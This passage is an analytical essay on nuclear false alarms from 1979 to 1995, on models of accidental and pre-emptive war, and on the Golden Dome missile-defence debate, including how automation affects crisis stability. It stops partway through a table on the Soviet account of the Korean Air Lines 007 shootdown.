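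In March 1980, a real missile launch caused a false alarm. Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of an exercise, and the possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the president's command aircraft had started to taxi. Satellites and radars would both have detected this launch, so confirmation by a second kind of sensor could not have prevented the alarm. Officers had to wait for a better estimate of where the missiles were going.

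### Test data on live displays

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing appeared on NORAD's live displays and was sent automatically to the other command posts. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected none, and the satellites, which were working normally, had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officers determined conclusively in less than six minutes that the attack was false, and that no nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert.

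Other accounts are less reassuring than Brown's. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's command aircraft, without him on board. Kimball (2019) states that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, which contradicts Brown. A later document release by the National Security Archive reports that eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack "was underway". Either the Archive's account and Brown's measure time from different moments, or Brown gave the president too favourable a version.

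It is also less certain than usually claimed that a technician caused the false alarm by loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. *Machine Failing* also mentions a momentary circuit failure at a ground station.

Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had made a recurrence impossible. Less than four months later, test data appeared as real data twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes a radar computer that mistook a simulated target for a real one on 5 March, and an operator in Australia who set a switch to the wrong position on 6 March. Staff recognised both errors immediately, partly because they knew tests were under way.

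Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Carter's officials sent a reply that Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought gratuitously insulting. Shulman also wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence", and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### The failed chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty chip that cost 46 cents began to replace some of the zeros with twos. The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Maryland centre's showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began to investigate.

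The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, used declassified records to reconstruct it in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 200 after 18 seconds |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
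| 02:29 | SAC's display is clear, and the crews are probably shutting down their engines |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
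| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between posts. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), NORAD's screens never showed the false data because they received their information by another route. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

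Why the alert lasted half an hour is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this much too generous, since NORAD had already rejected the data three times and calling the conference caused an aircraft to take off. The officers seem to have been following checklists that did not cover what to do about a display they did not believe.

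NORAD then added a software check to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. On 6 June the error returned, the check missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers blamed the chip, but NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and stray twos do not explain displays of 6 and 9,000 missiles. NORAD changed the format of its line-check messages and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

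The 3 a.m. phone call to Brzezinski may have come during the June 1980 alarm. Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, recalled in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski with a report of 250 missiles, then raised the number to 2,200, and finally called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the figure of 2,200 fit June better.

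### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that received the data, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The usual explanation for the alarm is sunlight reflected from high clouds. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says that tension was high at the time, with new American missiles about to arrive in Europe. Twenty-five days before the alarm, Soviet forces had shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007.

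Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. No official Soviet log of the night is public, so the details come mainly from Petrov. A semi-official Russian history mentions such an alarm but dates it to July 1983.

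Specialists disagree about whether Petrov prevented a war. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig thinks this very unlikely. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, so Petrov could not have stopped it, and at least three more levels of command would have assessed it. Soviet plans also assumed that the country would absorb a first strike. On a warning alone, the General Staff could at most have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, and nobody would have launched until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

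Podvig's argument is better documented, because it rests on how the Soviet Union built its forces and not on a guess about how its leaders would react under pressure. It shows that Petrov was one safeguard among several. But Podvig describes what the plans required, and nobody knows how an ageing and frightened leadership would have behaved if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

### The Norwegian rocket

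On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw a fast-climbing object with several stages, much like a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Russia's warning satellites mainly watched the American missile fields, so the lack of a satellite alert was weak evidence against a launch at sea. Within minutes the track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

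Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to the military command, for the first time. Some analysts therefore think this is the closest any nuclear power's leader has come to a launch decision over a false alarm. Others doubt that the alert was serious, and some commentators suspected that Yeltsin was trying to distract from the war in Chechnya. Russia was at peace with the United States, and a single missile would have made little sense as a first strike. There is good evidence that the radar crews took the rocket for a possible threat, but not for how close Yeltsin came to any decision.

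### Models of accidental nuclear war

In July 1980 an adviser to Carter suggested that the White House be seen to lead a study of the chances of nuclear war, according to Odom's *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (1980). Researchers outside government have since tried to put numbers on the risk. The simplest approach is to multiply a rate by two probabilities:

accidental wars per year = serious false alarms per year × P(leaders believe the alarm) × P(leaders launch before they learn the truth)

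The first term comes from the Senate's figures of four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about 2.7 a year. The other two terms are guesses, because no alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference. If the chance that leaders believe an alarm is between one in 1,000 and one in ten, and the chance that they then launch is between one in 100 and one in two, the estimate ranges from one war in 37,500 years to one in seven and a half years.

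Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built a fuller model in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). Its inputs were the rate of false alarms, the frequency of crises between the two countries and the probability that leaders would launch in response to a false alarm, with a range for each uncertain input. They ran the model under two assumptions, first that leaders might launch at any time and then that they might launch only during a crisis. Across both, the 90% ranges for the annual probability of war run from roughly 0.001% to 7%.

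Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, modelled crises instead of sensor errors in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and assumed that one in three such events would start one. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and used the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance per year of full-scale war from such a crisis.

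The historical record narrows the ranges only a little. No accidental nuclear war has occurred in the 66 years since the Thule alarm. If the annual risk has been constant, this rules out only a risk above about 4.5% a year, with 95% confidence. Testers use the same reasoning to limit the plausible error rate of a classifier with no recorded errors.

The risk that a false alarm causes a launch probably varies over time, and averages don't show this. The Senate counted about 98 possibly threatening alarms a year. If each had a one in a million chance of causing a launch in calm times and a one in 1,000 chance in a severe crisis, crises would account for about nine-tenths of the total risk even if they filled only 1% of the time. Yet nearly all the alarms that researchers can study happened outside severe crises.

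### Safeguards or luck

Officials have generally concluded that the safeguards worked. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, and they defended the order to start the bombers' engines as prudent and reversible. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) assured Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) observes that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation, and that nuclear powers have spent vast sums to prevent such escalation.

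The records largely bear this out for the American alarms. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers rejected warnings of a large attack because independent sensors contradicted them. The system was designed to provide that check, so the rejections didn't depend on chance or on one unusually calm person.

The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident, arguing that if the false alerts had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious dispute, commanders might have sent up the bombers or done something worse. The first coincidence is plausible, since Soviet launches had caused a threat assessment conference in March 1980, only eleven weeks before the chip's first long alarm. If both had happened in the same half hour, the satellites would have detected real missiles while the displays showed a false count of 2,020. Blair adds that American planners had by then adopted an option to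 launch missiles while under attack, which left less time for confirmation.

The repairs also give reason to doubt Brown's assurance. Test data was again mistaken for real data after he had said this was impossible, and the software check meant to catch the chip's error missed it. Privately, Brown was less confident. On 7 June he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his trust in the computers and that the situation was "very serious".

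There is good evidence that the safeguards could cope with one fault at a time when nobody expected an attack, but much less evidence about how they would perform in a crisis. The National Security Archive reports that false warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis and remained almost unknown for many years, but a handful of cases cannot support an assurance of "no chance".

Podvig draws a narrower lesson, that a human in the loop guarantees little if procedures assume that an attack may come at any minute. He asks what would have happened if the faulty display had been an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the system had reached its result. In June 1980 the numbers were recognisable as false because they were absurd and differed from post to post. A trained model that misidentified an object would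 probably produce a plausible picture, and a network would deliver the same picture to everyone. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues expected cautious bureaucracies to be slow to use machine learning in nuclear operations. The Pentagon's request in September 2026 for AI missile-warning software suggests that this caution is fading.

### How far the comparison with air defence goes

*Machine Failing* notes that scholars often compare the hazards of autonomous weapons to these nuclear close calls. The comparison partly holds, because in both settings people have to judge a software-generated display, and errors can arise after the sensors have worked correctly. The chip corrupted messages between command posts, much as the reuse of a track number may have misled the crew of the Vincennes.

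Leaders who receive a warning of nuclear attack may have as little as a few minutes to respond, but they can choose to wait, because submarines and other surviving forces could still retaliate. The crew of a ship or a missile battery may be killed if they wait and the incoming missile is real. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A nuclear alarm goes through several command posts and a head of government before a launch, while an air defence alert may go through only one officer, or nobody if the system is in automatic mode. The closest nuclear counterpart to automatic fire was Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for retaliation. Even Perimeter required conditions such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, and then a few officers in a bunker decided whether to launch.

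Nuclear duty officers also have a simpler judgement to make than air defence crews. They held several conferences a day about harmless events and had never seen a real attack, so they had good reason to doubt an alarm. An air defence crew in wartime may see hundreds of correct alerts for each false one. Petrov could reason that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, but a single aircraft or drone is an ordinary attack on a ship or a base.

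The decades without an accidental nuclear launch are poor evidence that air defence crews will catch false positives, and in combat they have sometimes failed to. The airliner shootdowns also do not show that nuclear warning officers are likely to fail. A false nuclear alarm harms nobody unless leaders act on it, whereas an interceptor that hits an airliner can kill everyone on board within seconds. Because the shootdown is not a nuclear strike, the government whose citizens were killed still has time to find out what happened before it decides how to respond.

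## How a wrong identification could make a crisis less stable

A government has time to investigate a shootdown only if it can safely wait. During a crisis it may fear that the other side is about to attack, and a mistaken launch or a missed missile can strengthen that fear. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). He compared it to a householder going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

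### When striking first pays

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compared the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and risking an enemy strike. In a simple version of this comparison, W1 is the cost of war to a country that strikes first, W2 is the higher cost to a country that the enemy strikes first, and peace costs nothing. If a government believes that the chance of an attack is p, waiting has an expected cost of p × W2, and striking first costs W1. Striking first pays only when:

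p > W1 / W2

Suppose a government puts the chance of attack at 1%, and then something happens that is ten times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. The odds of an attack rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. If W1/W2 is 0.9, the government would need to be 90% sure before striking, so the event makes no practical difference. If W1/W2 is 0.1, it would need to be only 10% sure, so 9% is just below the threshold and any further sign of an attack could lead it to strike.

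| W1/W2 | Strength of evidence needed if the starting belief is 1% | If the starting belief is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 times likelier if an attack is coming | None (already at the threshold) |
| 0.5 | 99 times | 9 times |
| 0.9 | 891 times | 81 times |

This is the rule an air defence crew uses to call a track hostile, applied to a whole country. The country loses W1 if it attacks wrongly and W2 − W1 if it waits wrongly.

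The ratio W1/W2 depends mostly on how much of the enemy's force a first strike would destroy. If both countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, striking first saves very little and the ratio is close to 1. If both keep their aircraft in the open on a few runways, it may be much lower. This is why strategists have long recommended forces that can survive an attack. The introduction to Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article on accidental war, presents such forces as protection against false alarms and pre-emptive attacks.

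The model makes striking first look somewhat too attractive, because it assumes that the strike always arrives in time. In Schelling's version, attacking an enemy that is already attacking has a value of 0, compared with 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack and −0.5 for being surprised. With these values, striking first becomes the better choice in the simple model once a country believes the chance that the enemy is attacking is above 33%, but Schelling's threshold is 50%.

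"Ten times as likely" is also a high estimate for most identification errors. A government planning a surprise attack has little reason to begin by shooting down an airliner, because that would warn its victim. But crews are more likely to shoot one down by mistake when they are on high alert, and a country may raise its alert because it plans an attack or because it fears one. Iran's high alert in January 2020, for example, came from fear of retaliation. A rival may therefore learn from a shootdown that the other side is frightened, but not whether it intends to strike.

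### How fear can feed on itself

Schelling asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear would raise the risk of war. He assumed that both sides calculate sensibly and know the chance that the other will attack anyway, through irrationality or a mistake. If that chance is 20% on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Both sides hold back unless the basic risk alone is high enough to make one of them attack, so the fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the risk.

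The result changes if the two sides are nervous, because each becomes more likely to shoot as the other looks more frightened. It also changes if they rely on imperfect warning systems. Schelling's example is a system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. A government that becomes more afraid of attack accepts weaker evidence, and so becomes more likely to retaliate against a seagull. Its rival sees the greater risk and lowers its own standard of evidence.

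A simplified version of his calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is a baseline b plus k times the other side's chance. If the two sides are alike, that chance settles at:

a = b / (1 − k)

With a baseline of 1%, the chance settles at 2% if k is 0.5 and at 10% if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the chance keeps rising until somebody attacks. Nobody has measured k for any pair of countries. k could even be negative, because better warning on one side makes a surprise attack on it less likely to succeed, which Schelling notes can make the other side more careful.

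In his model, both sides end up with more false alarms than they would choose under a binding agreement. If the two sides are identical, they would do better with no warning systems at all. But such an agreement would be hard to enforce, since the risk depends on how long officers will wait to be sure, which outsiders cannot observe. The same is true of Golden Dome, whose operators are supposed to choose a degree of automation, because a rival could not check that setting even if it could count the interceptors.

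### From one error to a wider war

The warning system Schelling describes triggers an attack on the other country, but an air defence system normally fires only at the object it has detected. Several more steps would therefore have to follow a misidentification before a war started.

After an airliner is shot down, the victims' government has to decide whether the act was deliberate. Jervis (1988) studied how governments misread their adversaries' intentions, and a shootdown during a crisis is easy to misread in this way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the government thinks the act was deliberate, a 30% chance that it then retaliates with force, and a 30% chance that the retaliation leads to a larger fight. The combined chance is 1.8%. In a severe crisis, each of the three might be 50%, for a combined chance of 12.5%. These invented figures illustrate that the danger comes mostly from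 the crisis in which the error occurs. Escalation by this path requires the government to act before it has good evidence, or to reject the evidence when it arrives.

A shootdown can also calm a crisis. Schelling describes brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls, so that the opponent backs down to escape it. A shootdown that nobody intended also shows both governments that they are losing control of events, and either may back down.

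A long-range interceptor fired at a false target could alarm a rival, because it is a large rocket that another country's warning satellites might detect. A short-range interceptor that explodes over the defender's own territory would probably alarm nobody abroad. The clearest danger comes from boost-phase defence, which aims to hit a missile while its engines are still burning and so might destroy another country's test missile or satellite launcher.

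The physicist Frederick Lamb, who chaired a 2025 study of missile defence for the American Physical Society, sets out the timing of an interception in his seminar slides, *Golden Dome* (Lamb, 2026). He allows 30 seconds to detect a launch, 15 to calculate its initial path and 30 to work out whether it is a space launch, a test or an attack. The interceptor then needs 45 to 75 seconds to reach the missile. A Russian Yars missile has to burn for about 150 seconds to reach Seattle, so a person would have at most 30 seconds to approve the shot, and possibly none. Some submarine-launched missiles need to burn for only 100 seconds, which leaves 25 seconds for the interceptor's flight. In March 1980, by contrast, American officers needed five minutes to establish where the missiles from a Soviet exercise had landed.

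Nearly every launch that a boost-phase system detected would be a test or a space launch, so even a small error rate would matter. But this risk requires interceptors in orbit and permission to fire them almost automatically, and neither exists yet.

A missed threat makes a crisis less stable more slowly. It can lead commanders to loosen their rules of engagement, as the US Navy did after the attack on the Stark, which puts airliners at more risk. It can also make a government doubt its warning system. If the government then expects an enemy strike to arrive unseen, it will expect W2 to be higher, and striking first will look better. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials fear a stealthy attack on their nuclear forces that their sensors would miss. Chinese officials therefore worry more about missed attacks than about false alarms, whereas American officials worry more about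 false alarms. China is investing in AI decision aids partly to reduce the risk of missing an attack. These aids should make China's leaders less anxious if they work, but they will produce more false alarms if engineers tune them to miss nothing.

A Soviet computer program called VRYAN shows how software can strengthen a belief that an attack is coming. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the KGB built it to compare Soviet and American strength and to tell the leadership when a pre-emptive nuclear strike would be necessary. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that fitted their leaders' fear that the United States wanted the ability to strike first. The program turned these reports into assessments that increased the fear, especially around a NATO exercise in 1983. Its output looked objective even though its input was biased. The case did not involve a radar misidentification.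 The Soviet Union did not attack, so the case supports only the claim that software can amplify fear.

False positives can weaken deterrence if they make defenders reluctant to fire. The hypothetical system described earlier detects 95% of threats. If its interceptors always hit and its crew fires at every alert, 5% of attackers get through. If past mistakes lead the crew to hold fire on half of its alerts, just over half of attackers get through. An enemy that would attack only with at least a one-in-three chance of success would be deterred in the first case but not in the second. The enemy could improve its chances further by imitating airliners, which would also put real airliners in more danger.

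The US Air Force imposed such hesitation on Patriot batteries in 2003. But an enemy can exploit hesitation only if it knows about it and expects it to last, and attacking an air defence crew would quickly end the crew's hesitation. Hesitation also prevents some of the shootdowns that could start the other paths to instability, so overall it could make a crisis either more or less stable.

Two automated defences might also react to each other. One side's system could fire at a false track, and the other side's could classify the interceptor as an attacking missile and fire back before anyone on either side understood what had happened. The closest combat example is from 2003, when an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for a threat and fired at it, and software could make the same mistake faster. A chain reaction would require each side's weapons to be within range of the other's,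 and both to fire without approval. That might happen in a narrow strait or along a contested border. It is much less likely between air defences hundreds of kilometres apart, because most of them shoot at aircraft and missiles and cannot hit each other.

### How a shield can threaten retaliation

Missile defence can prevent war by making an attack look futile. Between nuclear powers it can also make war more likely, because each relies on its ability to retaliate. Suppose country B has 400 warheads, and a surprise attack by country A would destroy 90% of them. B would have 40 left, and A could shoot down 30 of those.

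| | Warheads B launches | Shot down by A | Warheads that hit A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B strikes first | 400 | 30 | 370 |
| B retaliates after A's attack | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| B retaliates, and A has no defence | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The shield is nearly useless against a full attack but stops three-quarters of B's weakened retaliation, so it reduces the damage A would suffer after striking first. Because B knows this, it has more reason to launch its missiles on an uncertain warning, before it loses them. A false alarm in B's warning system becomes more dangerous, even though the system itself has not changed. This holds only if B believes that A's attack would destroy most of B's warheads, because the shield would make little difference if 350 survived.

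In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that nationwide missile defences in the two superpowers generally erode stability when they compete with the other side's missiles. They also thought some level of defence might stop accidental launches, unauthorised attacks and attacks by third countries without threatening either superpower's ability to retaliate. The first phase of the American system planned at the time seemed to exceed that level.

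### The dispute over Golden Dome

Both sides in the current dispute can draw on those findings. Supporters of missile defence argue that a reliable shield would protect cities and give adversaries less leverage. President Trump's order of January 2025 calls for protection against any adversary, including Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme's leaders have since described a narrower first goal.

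This narrower goal could reasonably be expected to improve stability. A strike on a country's leaders is tempting if it might prevent retaliation, so a defence that could stop a small strike would make one less tempting. Leaders who expected to survive could also wait longer for confirmation of a warning. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, published in October 2026, notes that some experts favour a smaller system against attacks by North Korea, accidental launches and limited strikes meant to coerce the United States. The argument holds only if the defence works against small attacks and Russia and China believe that it will stay small.

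That belief may be hard to maintain. The same article estimates that an unauthorised attack by one Russian submarine could involve 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, and that a limited coercive strike could involve about 60 warheads. A system able to stop 60 warheads would also stop all 40 retaliating warheads in the example above. Kent and Thaler's tolerable level applied to two superpowers with thousands of warheads each, and it would presumably be lower for a country with a smaller arsenal, such as China.

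Critics claim both that the shield will not work and that it will provoke Russia and China. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (November 2026) argues that these claims are compatible because adversaries plan against what a defence might become. A programme with an enormous budget and an ambitious official aim gives them reason to build more missiles and new kinds of weapon, however badly the first version performs. No treaty has limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces since February 2026, so Russia could quickly add warheads to existing missiles. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) also warns of an arms race without the promised protection.

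The cost figures support the critics. Interceptors in orbit are usually over the wrong part of the earth, so the United States would need many of them. According to Lamb, the 2025 American Physical Society study found that it would take about 6,000 to defend cities in the lower 48 states against a single solid-fuel missile, and about 60,000 against ten launched together. Countering one extra missile would cost the United States roughly 1,000 times what an adversary would spend to build it.

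There is also some evidence that adversaries respond to missile defence. In 2018 President Putin announced several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo, and presented them as an answer to American missile defences. But governments have an interest in blaming rivals for weapons they want anyway, and China was already expanding its arsenal before Golden Dome. The critics are probably right that missile defence leads rivals to build more weapons, but nobody can say how many warheads Golden Dome itself would add.

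The warning that crises could become faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes applies mainly to boost-phase interceptors, whereas the first stage of the defence may consist largely of existing ground-based systems. But if operators increase the automation as a threat accelerates, as General Guetlein has suggested, the system will be most automated during a crisis, when a mistake would be most likely to spread.

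### Does automation give leaders more time?

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a disagreement among researchers about automation. Some expect it to make decisions so fast that fighting escalates before people can stop it. Others expect it to provide better and earlier warning, which would give leaders longer to think.

In the optimistic case presented by Horowitz and colleagues, software can process sensor data faster than people can, which would leave more of a missile's 30-minute flight for the decision. It can also help staff recognise false alarms among large amounts of data and show that an adversary's forces are not preparing to attack. An adversary that knows its preparations would be visible has less to gain from surprise. In the model, better sensors lower the mistaken belief p in a quiet crisis and reduce the advantage of striking first. These benefits require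 the software to remain accurate in a crisis and leaders to use the time it saves to wait. Leaders gain no time if the military shortens its deadlines to match the faster software.

Automation could also reassure a government about its own forces. Former Soviet officers said that the Soviet Union built Perimeter, its semi-automatic retaliation system, to relieve its leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait, so W1/W2 moves closer to 1. But he has to trust the system not to launch by mistake, a risk that did not exist without it.

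The pessimistic case depends heavily on what the other side does. Horowitz and colleagues point out that fast automation may give one side more time if the other lacks it, but may leave both worse off if both react at machine speed. A government that fears losing within minutes might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let junior commanders launch them or plan to strike first. For conventional air defence, this argument works only if losing the first exchange would be close to decisive. That may be true for a small country with a few air bases, but it is less plausible for a large one with many bases and surviving nuclear forces.

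Leaders may also trust a warning system too much because it has worked well in peacetime. Engineers have no recordings of a real pre-emptive nuclear attack to train or test it on, so a good peacetime record mainly shows that the system can tell when no attack is under way. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments with secure forces to take fewer risks with automation, since they can survive a missed attack, and governments with vulnerable forces to accept more of it. The countries where a false alarm would be most dangerous may therefore be the most eager to automate.

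Some governments might even want the danger. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that could start a total war on any day, and that its owner could not switch off until the opponent gave in. An automated launch system could make a threat credible in the same way, because a computer would carry out the threat even if doing so were suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz developed this argument for nuclear weapons and found some, but inconsistent, support for it in experiments with British politicians and members of the public. The argument requires the opponent to believe that the automation is real, which is hard to demonstrate because outsiders cannot see what the software will do.

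### How rare pre-emptive wars are

Sceptics doubt that fear of attack starts many wars. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. Betts's *Striking First* (2003), which reports this count, explains that governments are rarely sure whether an enemy's preparations are aggressive or defensive. The losses from starting a war are certain, while the enemy's attack is only probable, so a government needs strong evidence to justify striking first.

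Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* reaches a similar conclusion from bargaining theory. Because war is costly for both sides, there is usually a range of settlements that both prefer to fighting. A first-strike advantage narrows this range but rarely eliminates it. A narrower range can still contribute to war because the two sides may fail to find a deal that both would accept.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a larger count than Reiter, classing between 19% and 33% of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic Wars as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29%. This does not contradict Reiter, because the larger count includes preventive wars, which governments start because they expect to be weaker in several years. Betts considers preventive wars common. A misidentified aircraft is much more relevant to a pre-emptive war, in which a government thinks an attack is imminent.

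Reiter's count does not refute the broader idea that war is more likely when the attacker has an advantage. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranks Jervis's article on that idea among the most influential articles on international relations of the previous 25 years. The incentive described by the first-strike model may be real but seldom enough to cause a war by itself.

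The three cases fit the model fairly well. Israel had narrow territory and relied on reservists whom it could not keep away from their jobs for long, so waiting would have been very harmful. In 1914 the great powers' war plans depended on rapid mobilisation, and once one of them began, the others feared falling behind. Neither of these two cases began with a sensor error, but in both, leaders expected to lose so much by going second that they acted on uncertain evidence.

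Reiter's count is good evidence that a single shootdown would be unlikely to set off a pre-emptive war between governments that have time to deliberate. It is weaker evidence about automated forces, because in all three wars it counts, people had days or weeks to decide. It also leaves out smaller escalations, such as a retaliatory strike on the battery that fired, which could still kill many people. Mistaken fear also contributed to at least one of the three wars. China intervened in Korea partly because it expected American forces to attack it once they reached the border, which Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have done.

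## What happened after mistaken shootdowns, and what surveys and wargames add

Pre-emptive wars are rare, and none of the best-known airliner shootdowns has led to one. The table compares the aftermath of five of these shootdowns, all of which happened during a war or an international confrontation.

| Flight | Public admission | Higher military alert by the victims' side | Armed retaliation | Outcome |
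|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007 (1983) | After 5 days | None known | None | The Soviet Union paid no compensation |
| Iran Air 655 (1988) | The same day | Iran was already at war | None by Iran's armed forces | The United States paid the families in 1996 |
| Malaysia Airlines 17 (2014) | Russia denies responsibility | None known | None | Sanctions, murder convictions and rulings against Russia |
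| Ukraine International 752 (2020) | After 3 days | None known | None | Canada and three other countries sued Iran |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 (2024) | After nine and a half months | None known | None | Compensation agreement in April 2026 |

### Korean Air Lines 007

On 31 August 1983 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 left Anchorage, Alaska, for Seoul with 269 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, reconstructed the flight in its 1993 *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*. The airliner began to drift north of its route soon after take-off and flew on for more than five hours with no sign that its crew had noticed. It crossed the Kamchatka peninsula and then the island of Sakhalin, where the Soviet Union had important military bases. Soviet fighters tried and failed to intercept it over Kamchatka. About an hour and three-quarters after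 the first attempt, a fighter pilot near Sakhalin fired two missiles, at least one of which hit the airliner, killing everyone on board.

The pilot's commanders thought the aircraft was an American RC-135, a reconnaissance version of the Boeing 707. An RC-135 had been flying north-east of Kamchatka that night, and Soviet officers assumed the aircraft coming towards them was the same one. American officials said the two aircraft never came closer than 75 nautical miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*. The officers matched a track to the wrong aircraft, much as the crew of the Vincennes may have done when a track number was reused. The Soviet system was slower than the one on the Vincennes and had poorer data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (2013) describes inaccurate radar tracking and pilots who were slow to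 find the target.

The officers on Sakhalin had much more time than a ship's crew under attack, and some of them had doubts. The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007* argues that the evidence contradicted the theory that the intruder was an RC-135, because it was flying higher and faster than any RC-135 the Soviets had observed. One officer repeatedly urged caution and said it was very odd for an intruder to fly so straight for so long. But the airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace, so the commanders ordered the attack without making a thorough effort to identify it, even though nobody on the ground was in danger.

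In 1983, the Soviet government took five days to admit that its pilot had shot down a South Korean passenger aircraft. Martynov's (1992) review of Soviet archives, *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, records how the official account changed.

| Date in September 1983 | Soviet account |
|---|---|
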